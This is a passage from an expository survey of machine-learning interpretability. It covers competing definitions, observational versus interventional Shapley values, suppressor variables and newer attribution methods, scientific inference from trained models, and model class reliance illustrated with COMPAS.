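Their main example is a neural network, used in a hospital, that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Someone could explain one of its outputs by listing the image's pixel values, every weight in the network, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The output can be deduced from these premises. Nobody could take in such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is still an explanation, because whether premises explain a result doesn't depend on who reads them. In their view, making a network more complex therefore makes it harder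 to understand but no less explainable.

They classify the ways to make an explanation easier:

- Someone can explain fewer cases. If a network outputs the absolute value of a number, "the output equals the input" is a correct explanation for positive numbers and a wrong one for −3.
- Someone can replace the network with a simpler function that gives similar outputs. A decision tree can imitate a network as closely as anyone likes, but in practice the tree becomes very large, which cancels the benefit.
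- Someone can restate the explanation exactly in a more familiar form, as a translator does for a reader who knows only one language.

Some philosophers object that an explanation nobody understands is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't understand, as students often do while learning. Much of this dispute is about what the word "explanation" means. Erasmus and colleagues agree that someone who asks a hospital to explain a diagnosis and gets a list of weights can reasonably complain, but they say the complaint is about understanding. On their view, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability may really be one between accuracy and understandability.

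Gambhir and colleagues, the physicists who used Newton's law as their example, put the two terms in the opposite order. For them, people first interpret a formula and then explain it by connecting it to scientific knowledge. A physicist could therefore call a model "interpretable but not yet explainable" while a philosopher calls the same model "explainable but not yet interpretable", and they would differ only in their use of the words.

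Erasmus and colleagues regard "interpreting data" as a derivative phrase for improving an explanation that involves data. Oddly, a program that describes patterns in a company's million unread reviews would then be producing a first explanation, not an interpretation, because the company has no explanation to improve. The definition also needs a separate account of what makes an explanation understandable to a given person, and Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that without one, nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded.

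### Meeting the aims without interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan doubts that the term is worth defining. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she argues that the search for definitions is misguided because it limits the possible solutions to making networks more transparent, when the problems that lead people to demand interpretability can be solved in other ways.

Several of Lipton's aims support her. Researchers can find out whether a model will work at another hospital by testing it there. Even a perfectly transparent model of patients' records may not settle whether a drug causes birth defects. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical models is a problem in so far as it may undermine efforts to make sure that models generalise and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. One strategy he examines is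 reliabilism, roughly the view that a good record of reliability can justify relying on a model.

The pneumonia case is difficult for this approach. Tests on held-back records would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the patients in those records had received the same hospital care. A trial could have exposed it, but at a risk to patients. Doctors noticed the problem because they could read a rule. Krishnan's argument is strongest when someone has already thought of the right test, and interpretability is especially useful when that hasn't happened.

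Erasmus and colleagues find her point about other solutions compelling but deny that it is a reason to stop defining the term. Räz adds that people who want to challenge a model's decisions need to know what it predicts, so some functional interpretability is valuable in its own right.

Legal rules also differ in who needs to understand what. Lipton discusses European rules on a right to explanation for people affected by automated decisions. He argues that, to be useful, such an explanation should rest on claims that could be proved false, and people should have a way to change the decision if those claims are proved false. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that deployers, the organisations using a system, be able to interpret its output. This is one of the duties for high-risk systems that the EU postponed in 2026. A hospital might know that an output of 0.12 means a 12% risk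 of death, and know when to rely on it, without being able to give a patient any reason for the number.

### The case for one definition

Murphy's 2023 textbook on probabilistic machine learning takes the most sceptical position. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports his conclusion that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". The paper traces this conclusion to the long lists of desirable properties in the literature and to interpretability's dependence on the user and the task. Molnar's *Interpretability* says only that a mathematical definition is difficult.

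Barbiero and colleagues answer that the lack of a formal definition has held the field back, because without one researchers can't test whether a model is interpretable or work out how to build one that is. If a paper calls its method interpretable without stating conditions, no result can contradict that claim. They propose four conditions, similar to those in their other papers: inference equivariance, keeping only the information that matters for the task, sharing the user's concepts, and belonging to a class of functions the user can reason about.

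Conditions like these can rule out specific methods and models. Barbiero and colleagues reject feature attribution, which scores each input by its importance, because it doesn't reduce the inputs to a smaller set that a user could check. They also hold that medical risk models should be monotonic, meaning the risk moves in only one direction as a finding increases, and that unconstrained deep networks are therefore not interpretable in this field. Other researchers can dispute these verdicts more easily than they could if the term were undefined.

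Applied strictly, though, the monotonicity requirement would class the additive pneumonia model as uninterpretable, because the model's predicted risk falls above the age of 100. Yet anyone can see the fall on the graph, which alerted researchers to a probable mistake. The model fails the requirement because it is medically implausible, not because it is hard to understand.

The four conditions don't refute Murphy either. Three of them refer to a particular user, and Barbiero and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified how this user reasons. A linear model with 1,000 inputs might meet the conditions for a statistician but not for a patient. The result depends on the user even though the mathematical form does not, which Murphy could accept. Barbiero and colleagues hypothesise that the four conditions are enough, and concede that researchers have no agreed way to formalise some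 properties, such as simplicity.

They also unify the literature partly by leaving some of it out. They claim that their first condition covers Murdoch and colleagues' definition, which they describe as a person's ability to simulate a model. But for Murdoch and colleagues, simulatability is only one of several properties that make it easier to extract knowledge from a model. None of the four conditions covers the biologist who learns about genes.

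### What a claim has to name

Lipton's simpler remedy for untestable claims is that every claim about interpretability should specify a definition. A paper that claims transparency can show it directly, while one that offers a post hoc interpretation should state an objective and give evidence that the interpretation achieves it.

A paper can often state what it means to explain in one sentence. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes classifying kinds of interpretability both by which part of machine learning people want to explain and by which part they use to explain it. For example, a doctor who reads the asthma graph uses part of the model to explain the model, while a company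 that has a language model summarise its reviews uses a model to explain data.

A paper could replace "this model is interpretable" with "doctors who have studied the asthma graph can predict how the risk score changes when a patient has asthma". The new claim specifies an object (the model), an audience (doctors) and a purpose (prediction), so it can be refuted without a universal definition of interpretability. It could easily be false, because the asthma graph leaves out the separate effect of the disease count.

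But a claim can name all three and still be impossible to refute, as in "This graph helps doctors understand the model so that they can trust it." The claim must also specify what result would count against it. Haufe and colleagues, whose argument the next section covers, call for formal definitions of the problem for a similar reason. Researchers should settle these details before they run the study, because otherwise they can look afterward for whichever audience happened to do well.

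Pluralists have a harder time comparing methods. If one team tests whether doctors can predict a model's output and another tests whether hypotheses about headlines hold up on new headlines, neither method can be ranked as more interpretable. This matters little, because no hospital or newspaper has to choose between the two. When two methods serve the same purpose, researchers can compare them only by using the same test, but each team often designs its own. Advocates of a single definition are right that this is a serious weakness, but agreeing on one test for each purpose would fix it without limiting "interpretability" to one meaning.

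## When an explanation of the model is not an explanation of the data

A borrower turned down by a bank wants to know which of her answers affected the output of the bank's model, while a biologist who trains a model on data from cancer patients wants to know which genes are associated with the outcome, whether or not the model used them. Both might use feature attribution, which scores a model's inputs. One of the most popular attribution methods has two versions, which can give different scores for the same model and the same case.

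### The Shapley value and its two versions

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. When researchers apply the rule to a model, the members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Imagine an analyst who learns the inputs' values one at a time and updates the output she expects after each. An input gets credit for the change that its value brings about. That change depends on what she already knew, so the rule averages it over every possible order:

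φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, the sum covers all M! orders, S is the set of inputs that come before input i in each order, and v(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, list the properties that make the rule attractive. For example, the scores add up to the whole difference, and an input that never changes v gets a score of zero. Only this rule has all of the properties, but it has them for any v, so they don't determine how to calculate an expected output when some inputs are unknown.

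*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to fill in the unknown inputs when computing Shapley values. *Interventional* Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset regardless of the known inputs, which breaks the dependence between known and unknown inputs. *Observational* Shapley values draw them only from cases that share the known values. Suppose a model takes height and weight, and the analyst knows only that someone is two metres tall. The interventional version averages the model's output over everybody's weight, including small children's, while the observational version averages it over the weights of people that tall.

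Critics object that the interventional version runs the model on impossible cases, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 15 kilograms. Its name is also misleading, because the intervention changes only the model's input, not anyone's height. Heskes and colleagues call these values "marginal" instead.

### An input that the model ignores

In this example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.8. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. The case to explain is x = (1, 1). Because of the correlation, if one input is 1, the expected value of the other is 0.8.

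| What the analyst knows | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, learning x₁ raises the expected output by 1 in either order and learning x₂ never changes it, so the values are (1, 0). In the observational column, learning x₁ raises the expected output by 1 if it comes first but only by 0.2 if it comes after x₂, for an average of 0.6. Learning x₂ raises it by 0.8 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after x₁, for an average of 0.4. The values are (0.6, 0.4), so an input that the model never uses gets 40% of the credit.

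Both calculations are correct. The interventional values describe the function, whose output doesn't change when x₂ does, while the observational values reflect the fact that someone who knows x₂ can make a good guess at the output. Some researchers want to add a requirement called Dummy, under which an input that never affects the function's output must get zero. This would rule out observational values, although they satisfy all of Shapley's original conditions.

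The observational version can even rank the ignored input first. For x = (1, 2), the same steps give 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. Anyone who tried to change the output by adjusting the highest-scoring input would fail, because the model ignores x₂.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real records. They trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict who would die within five years. They left out body mass index, then scored it with both versions. The interventional version gave it zero importance, while the observational version gave it some, and the model's actual inputs relatively less, because body mass index is correlated with them. An observational score for waist circumference therefore depends on which other columns the analyst includes in the explanation, even columns that the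 model never received.

They think an observational score for race could reveal whether a model still reconstructs it from other inputs after a lender has removed race from the data the model uses. They concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for race.

### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on whether people want scores that are "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their paper has one experiment for each.

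To test explanations of the model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending website LendingClub to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then reset up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

This result was certain before anyone ran the test. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, and in a linear model with coefficients β and average inputs μ, the interventional value is

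φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Resetting input i to its average lowers the log odds by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is also the input's interventional value. Ranking inputs by interventional value therefore ranks them by how well they will do on the test, so no other ranking can beat it. Chen and colleagues point out this connection but still present the experiment as evidence.

The case for interventional values doesn't depend on the experiment. A rejected applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, and a score for an input the model doesn't use would waste her time. But the test measures only the model's output, not whether an applicant who changed her answers would be more likely to repay. In practice, she could rarely change one answer without changing others.

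Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and the gene it keeps may not be one of the 40.

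Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did at each position in the ranking. Both did better than a random order, which would place about four of the 40 among the first 100 genes.

Unlike the loan test, this one could have had the opposite result. Suppose the Lasso keeps one gene and drops another that has a correlation of 0.8 with it. As in the worked example, the dropped gene gets some of the credit, and it gets the same amount whether or not it affects the response. Sharing credit therefore helps identify some genes that affect the response, but it also wrongly credits some that don't. The benefit outweighed the harm here, but one test on an invented response that is a plain sum of genes doesn't show that it usually will.

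Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, a linear model whose penalty allows weight to be spread across correlated genes. Its interventional values also divided credit among those genes. A biologist can therefore get closer to an answer about the data by training a different model, while still using an attribution method that describes the model.

### Suppressor variables

An input can have a high observational value without being related to the target, despite what the phrase "true to the data" suggests. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is associated with blood pressure but not with age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can judge a reading better if it also receives the patient's age and subtracts the normal level for that age. Age then improves the prediction, although the disease is equally common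 at every age. Age is a *suppressor variable* in this example, which means that it is independent of the target but removes noise from another input.

Their simplest example has a target Y and an input X₂ that are independent of each other, and a second input

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Let Y and X₂ be standard normal, and take the case x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where Y = 1.

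| What the analyst knows | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, only x₂ changes the expected output, so the values are (0, 1) and all the credit goes to the input that is unrelated to the target. In the observational column, learning x₂ = 1 on its own changes nothing, because X₁ averages −1 in such cases and cancels it. Whichever input the analyst learns last gets all the credit, so the values are (0.5, 0.5). Switching from the interventional to the observational version doesn't solve the problem, because x₂ still gets half the credit.

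Many other methods have the same flaw. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with two classes. In that problem, the suppressor gets a non-zero score from LIME, which fits a linear model near one case, from partial dependence plots, and from methods that shuffle an input and measure the loss of accuracy. Looking only at the top scores doesn't help, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

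The same paper found that some methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output across the dataset. In the example above, that covariance is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The successful methods all use the correlations in the training data, whereas many of the others use only the model.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. Only pixels in the left half carried information about the class, while a distracting pattern covered parts of both halves. The methods were scored on how well they picked out the informative pixels, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. LIME and the shuffling methods levelled off at about 0.6, and Pattern came close to 1.

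This benchmark counts a pixel as important only if the pixel is associated with the class. The trained classifiers also put weight on the right half of the image, because that helped them cancel the distraction, and a method that correctly reported those weights scored lower as a result. The benchmark therefore rewards a description of the data, while the loan test rewards a description of the model, so neither can establish which kind of description people should want.

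### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn the complaint into a formal requirement, the *statistical association property*. A method has it if a non-zero score for an input always indicates a statistical association between that input and the target:

input j gets a non-zero score ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

The requirement applies in only one direction, so a method may give zero to an input that is associated with the target. They call the property necessary but not sufficient for the purposes people usually have in mind.

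Those purposes are to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change in the world. Haufe and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably use popular methods to answer the relevant questions about models, training data or individual inputs, because the methods systematically assign importance to inputs that are independent of the target. They extend the criticism to models that are supposedly interpretable by design. For example, in the simple linear model f = x₁ + x₂, a reader who takes the two equal weights as evidence that both inputs are related to Y will be wrong about one of them.

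The argument is strong when the goal is discovery or choosing interventions. A doctor who lowered a patient's suppressor score would not change the disease. The argument is weaker when the goal is to learn about the model itself. Suppose a hiring test gives men five points more than women for reasons unrelated to the job, and the best model adds five points back for women. Sex is then a suppressor, and an attribution method that gives it a high score is right about the model, because a man and a woman with the same test result get different outputs. A regulator can use that score to check whether the model treats men and women differently, but it would mislead her about whether sex predicts how well people do the job.

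Haufe and colleagues make a related point about what it means for a model to "use" an input. In their simplest example, entering a higher x₂ into the model raises the output. But if X₂ rose in the world, X₁ would fall by the same amount and the output would not change. The interventional value of 1 therefore describes only the effect of editing the model's input.

### What "contained in the data" leaves open

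Defenders of the scores for X₂ can reasonably reply that the data do contain a relationship between X₂ and Y, although it doesn't appear when those two variables are examined alone. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, who are among the critics, themselves note that a suppressor depends on the target once the other input is known. In the example, X₁ alone accounts for half of the variance in Y, X₂ alone accounts for none, and the two together account for all of it. When X₁ is 0, X₂ and Y are equal. Anyone with the dataset could confirm this without training a model.

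As with the Harvard admissions records, Murdoch and colleagues' phrase "contained in data" doesn't specify which kind of relationship counts, so "X₂ is related to Y" is true on one reading and false on the other. Their accuracy criteria don't resolve the ambiguity, because the model predicts Y perfectly and the interventional values describe the model correctly.

The statistical association property is based on the reading that treats each input separately, and this has a drawback. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has two switches and is on only when exactly one of them is up. If people leave each switch up half the time, independently of the other, the four rows below are equally common.

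| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lamp is on in half of the cases whether the first switch is up or down, and the same is true of the second switch. Each switch on its own is independent of the lamp, so a method with the property must give both of them zero, although nothing else controls the lamp. When the lamp is on, both kinds of Shapley value give each switch a quarter, and the two quarters add up to the difference between the lamp's value of 1 and its average of one half. Haufe and colleagues mention that researchers hope to use these methods to discover diseases that depend on a complex interaction of unknown genes. If two genes worked like the switches, any method with the property would give both of them zero.

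The same table can also describe a coded message. Y is the bit someone wants to send, X₂ is a secret key, and X₁ is the bit she transmits, which is 1 if the message and the key differ. The four rows are again equally common. But here X₂ is a suppressor, which helps recover the message without affecting it. Unlike flipping a switch, which changes the lamp, changing the key changes only the transmission.

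The two datasets are identical, and so is the best model for each. A method that receives only the data and the model must give X₂ the same score in both cases, and someone who cares about causes will consider that score wrong in at least one.

### Attempts at a remedy

Haufe and colleagues propose that developers start with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and then design a method to solve it, instead of inventing an algorithm first and finding uses for it later. Developers would check the method both by proof and on artificial data with known answers. A regulator who worries about discrimination, a doctor who worries about misleading inputs and a developer who wants to delete unused columns would get different methods. Haufe and colleagues say that no current method serves all three.

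Meanwhile, researchers have extended Pattern, which dates from 2014 and was made for linear models. A 2025 method called PatternGAM applies the idea to additive models like the one for pneumonia. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply it to single predictions by any model. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a simple linear model near the case, as LIME does. It then takes training examples near the case and measures how each input varies with the simple model's output ỹ:

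aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the scores stable when few examples are nearby. Gjølbye and colleagues use ỹ instead of the true label because scores based on the true label would explain the task rather than the model.

They tested PatternLocal on artificial images whose class depends on small shapes like Tetris pieces. It clearly beat the other methods in most of the harder settings. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the background noise was correlated, simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model at all, did as well or better. The researchers also tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers. This kept the comparison fair, but people explaining a real model don't have such answers.

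One of their examples shows a problem with the property. The label depends on the product of two hidden signals, and the three inputs are the first signal plus a distraction, the second signal minus the distraction, and the distraction itself. PatternLocal assigns zero importance to the distraction and generally nonzero importance to the other two inputs, which seems sensible. But each of those two inputs, taken alone, is also independent of the label, so under the property as Haufe and colleagues state it, both should get zero too.

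Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that scoring one input at a time is not enough. (Their printed illustration, the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, doesn't work, because the product is 1 only when both inputs are, which makes it associated with each of them. The lamp does work.) They think the missing ingredient is causal knowledge, and they explain why with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Her blood glucose is

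G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the grams of carbohydrate she ate and Y is 1 if she has diabetes. A reading of 130 is about what one would expect from a healthy person after 110 grams, or from a diabetic after 10 grams. For a given reading, a big breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely. Observational Shapley values accordingly give carbohydrates a negative score, which a careless reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects people from diabetes.

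Their method keeps Shapley's averaging but changes how it treats the inputs that the analyst already knows. It asks what would happen if someone had set those inputs by hand:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

The notation do(S) means that an outside intervention fixed the inputs in S, which cuts them off from their usual causes. A glucose reading that somebody has set carries no information about diabetes, so the size of the breakfast has nothing to explain away and gets a score of zero. Martin and Haufe prove that an input gets zero whenever the causal diagram has no path that could associate it with the target. The method also distinguishes the lamp from the coded message, since it still gives credit to the switch but no longer gives any to the key.

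In the suppressor example, when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the formula gives the suppressor a score of 0 and X₁ a score of 0.5. The score for X₁ is the average of its contribution when the analyst learns it first, which is 0, and its contribution when someone has already set X₂, which is 1. The two scores add up to 0.5, although the prediction is 1 above the average. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the scores account for the whole prediction, the property that attracted many people to Shapley values.

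It also doesn't explain a model. The formula contains the target Y but no trained function f, and the models an analyst has to fit are only tools for estimating it. The method therefore suits the biologist but can't explain why the bank's model turned down the rejected borrower. By contrast, the causal Shapley values that Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020 use causal knowledge but keep f, and in the suppressor example they are still (0.5, 0.5).

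Martin and Haufe tried their method on measurements of eight proteins whose causal relationships biologists had already mapped. For two proteins that ordinary Shapley values had scored oddly, the new scores were closer to the scores each protein gets when examined alone. This is weak support for the method, because nobody knows the correct scores and Martin and Haufe argue that examining inputs alone is incomplete.

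The method also takes a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, it must consider more than 500,000 sets of other inputs for each one. A bigger obstacle is that the method needs the causal diagram. Programs can sometimes infer one from data under strong assumptions, as Martin and Haufe did for simulated linear systems. But the lamp and the coded message produce the same table, so no one can tell from the table alone whether X₂ is a switch or a key.

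## When a model can be read as evidence about the world

Telling the lamp from the coded message requires knowledge of causes, but many researchers would be satisfied with knowing associations. A teacher may only want to know how students with good grades in one subject tend to do in another, and she might learn this from a model trained on school records. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) set out the conditions for this kind of inference in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*.

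### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish *model audit*, which means examining a model to learn about the model, from *scientific inference*, which means examining it to learn about the process that produced the data. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against something she already knows, such as the right answers or the law, whereas a scientist has to trust the model because she hopes to learn something new from it. An auditor may also want to see what the model does with impossible inputs, such as a two-metre adult who weighs 15 kilograms, but a scientist has no use for that result. The two goals still depend on each other. Freiesleben and colleagues advise scientists to audit and improve a model several times before drawing conclusions from it.

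Inference is easiest when every part of a model stands for something. In Newton's law, for example, r is a distance and each m is a mass. Freiesleben and colleagues call such models *elementwise representational*. Their main example is an invented researcher, Laura, who uses real records from two Portuguese public schools to study how language skills are related to mathematical skills. Grades run from 0 to 20, and she starts with a straight line:

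predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Laura can read these numbers as facts about students if her assumptions hold, including that the relationship is a straight line. The model's mean squared error on test data is 16.0, so its predictions are typically off by about four points.

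Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available inputs, which include study time, absences and the parents' education. Its error is 8.9, which means that its predictions typically miss by about three points. (A linear model with all the inputs might also have beaten one with a single input, so this doesn't prove that she needed a network.) But she can no longer learn about students by reading the model's parameters. A large weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues say that only the model as a whole represents the world, and they call this *holistic representationality*.

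Some researchers hope to find a meaning for each part of a network. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt this will work, citing a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They add that changing a unit associated with a concept generally doesn't affect the prediction the way changing the concept would. This is a good argument against interpreting single units, but a weaker one against sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful combinations of units. However, a feature with a clear meaning still describes the network, which may represent the world inaccurately.

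### From a question to an answer

If Laura can't read the parts, she needs to know what the whole network stands for. That depends on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With unlimited data and a perfect training procedure, a model trained on squared error would output the average outcome for each combination of inputs:

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

Freiesleben and colleagues call this ideal model the *optimal predictor*. For absolute error, it would output the median instead, and for a classifier scored only on whether it is right, it would output the most probable class. A real network at best approximates the optimal predictor, so we can't use it to answer a question that we couldn't answer with the optimal predictor.

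Their procedure has five steps. Laura first states her question formally as E[Y | Xₚ], the expected mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade.

In the second step, she checks whether the optimal predictor could answer this. It takes all the inputs, while her question mentions only one, so she has to average over the others:

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that study time is the only other input. Among students with a Portuguese grade of 14, 60% study for long hours and have an expected mathematics grade of 13, while the other 40% have an expected grade of 10.5. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 14 is then

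0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 12

Laura can get the 13 and the 10.5 from the network, but she has to get the 60% and the 40% from the records of students with a 14 in Portuguese. If 30% of the whole school study for long hours, averaging over the whole school gives 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 10.5 = 11.25, which is not the expected grade of students with a 14 in Portuguese. Interventional Shapley values ignore the dependence between inputs in the same way, so they are unsuitable for this kind of question. A network trained on absolute error would also be unsuitable, because it predicts medians, and averaging the medians of groups doesn't generally give the overall mean or median.

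The third step turns this calculation into a procedure that works on any model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this procedure a *property descriptor*. It must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the model changes the answer only slightly. A network close to the optimal predictor will then give an answer close to the true one.

In the fourth step, Laura estimates the answer from a limited number of records by averaging the network's predictions for the students at each Portuguese grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points. She justifies this by pointing out that students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. But the copies contain no new students, and they pair each altered grade with the circumstances of a student who didn't get it.

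The resulting curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. The fifth step is to decide how much to trust this result.

### Model error and estimation error

Laura's answer can be wrong for two reasons. *Model error* is the difference between the optimal predictor's answer and her network's answer. If the network predicts 12 for students who study long hours when their true average is 13, that contributes to model error. *Estimation error* arises because she computes the network's answer from a finite set of students instead of the true distribution. If 60% of students with a Portuguese grade of 14 study long hours but only half of those in her records do, that contributes to estimation error.

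Laura can reduce estimation error by collecting attributes from more students. She doesn't need their mathematics grades, because she only has to run the network on their attributes. This wouldn't reduce model error, which depends on how well the network has learned and accounts for most of the uncertainty in her example. The confidence interval that includes both errors is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, so the flat ends of the curve may not be real.

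The combined interval depends on an assumption that nobody can test. The training procedure must be *unbiased*, meaning that if Laura could repeat it on many fresh datasets, the resulting networks would on average equal the optimal predictor. Suppose that students with an 18 in Portuguese have an expected mathematics grade of 16, but her training procedure tends to smooth out extremes and gives 14.5 on average. Retraining on new samples would produce answers clustered around 14.5, so a narrow interval could miss 16. This is a strong assumption because many procedures, such as the Lasso, deliberately introduce bias to make predictions more stable.

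Laura also didn't need a network for this question. Every student in her data has a mathematics grade, so she could have averaged the actual mathematics grades of the students at each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when other means are more reliable. They recommend one when the inputs are easy to collect and the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future. For example, a school might know the Portuguese grades and study habits of thousands of students who haven't yet taken the mathematics exam. The model can then estimate outcomes for cases that fall between known ones, but it is much less reliable for cases outside their range.

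### Equally accurate models can disagree

Laura gets different curves from different models that predict about equally well. In the simplest case, a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that x₁ = x₂ in every record. A model with weights (1, 0) outputs x₁ and a model with weights (0, 1) outputs x₂, so they make the same prediction for every record, and no test on such data could favour one over the other. But someone who ranks inputs by weight would put x₁ first in one model and last in the other.

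In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) drew attention to how many different models can fit the same data well. He contrasted statisticians who assume that a particular kind of random process generated the data with those who treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that works. He criticised the first group, then the great majority, for drawing questionable conclusions. Course slides from Bowdoin College illustrate one of his reasons with two data scientists whose different models of the same data both pass the usual tests of fit. If each describes nature by describing their model, their accounts will differ. Breiman named this multiplicity of good models the *Rashomon effect* after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

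Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, respond by studying all the good models together. They start with a measure for a single model. *Model reliance* is the factor by which a model's expected error grows when somebody scrambles one input, giving each record the value from another record picked at random:

MR = error with the input scrambled / ordinary error

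A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the input, and a value of 2 means the model's error doubles. In the example with two copies, suppose the outcome is the measurement, with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.25. For squared error, a model that puts weight w on x₁ and 1 − w on x₂ has a reliance of 1 + 8w² on x₁.

| Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Ordinary error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
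|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 9 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 9 |

*Model class reliance* is the range of these values across all models in a chosen class whose error exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount ε. If the class contains linear models with nonnegative weights, the range for x₁ here is at least 1 to 9. No good model in the class relies much on a variable whose upper limit is low, and every good model relies on a variable whose lower limit is high. A range from 1 to 9 means the data don't determine how much a model has to use x₁.

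However, the range depends on the class of models. The weights (2, −1) predict just as well because the two inputs are equal, and they give a reliance of 33 on x₁. If the class doesn't limit the weights, the range has no upper limit.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. American courts use its scores to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. They used the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and trained models to predict the COMPAS score itself, so the real-world process they wanted to learn about was another model. They allowed errors up to about 10% above the reference model's.

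| Inputs | Reliance of the reference model | Range over good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences, whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score. The reference model's reliance of 1.09 could not support this conclusion alone, because another model that fits as well might have relied on race and sex far more. The conclusion assumes that the class contains at least one good model that relies on these inputs, or on unrecorded stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does. The upper limit of 3.61 also depends on the class. It is the highest reliance of any model in the class, good or bad, because a penalty on complexity excludes models with higher values, but COMPAS itself could exceed it.

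To test what happens when the model class is wrong, Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes from a known curve and analysed them with straight lines. With moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true function's reliance at the intended rate, while intervals from refitting a single model had begun to fail. However, their intervals were about two to four times as wide. With stronger curvature, both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals shrank around a wrong answer.

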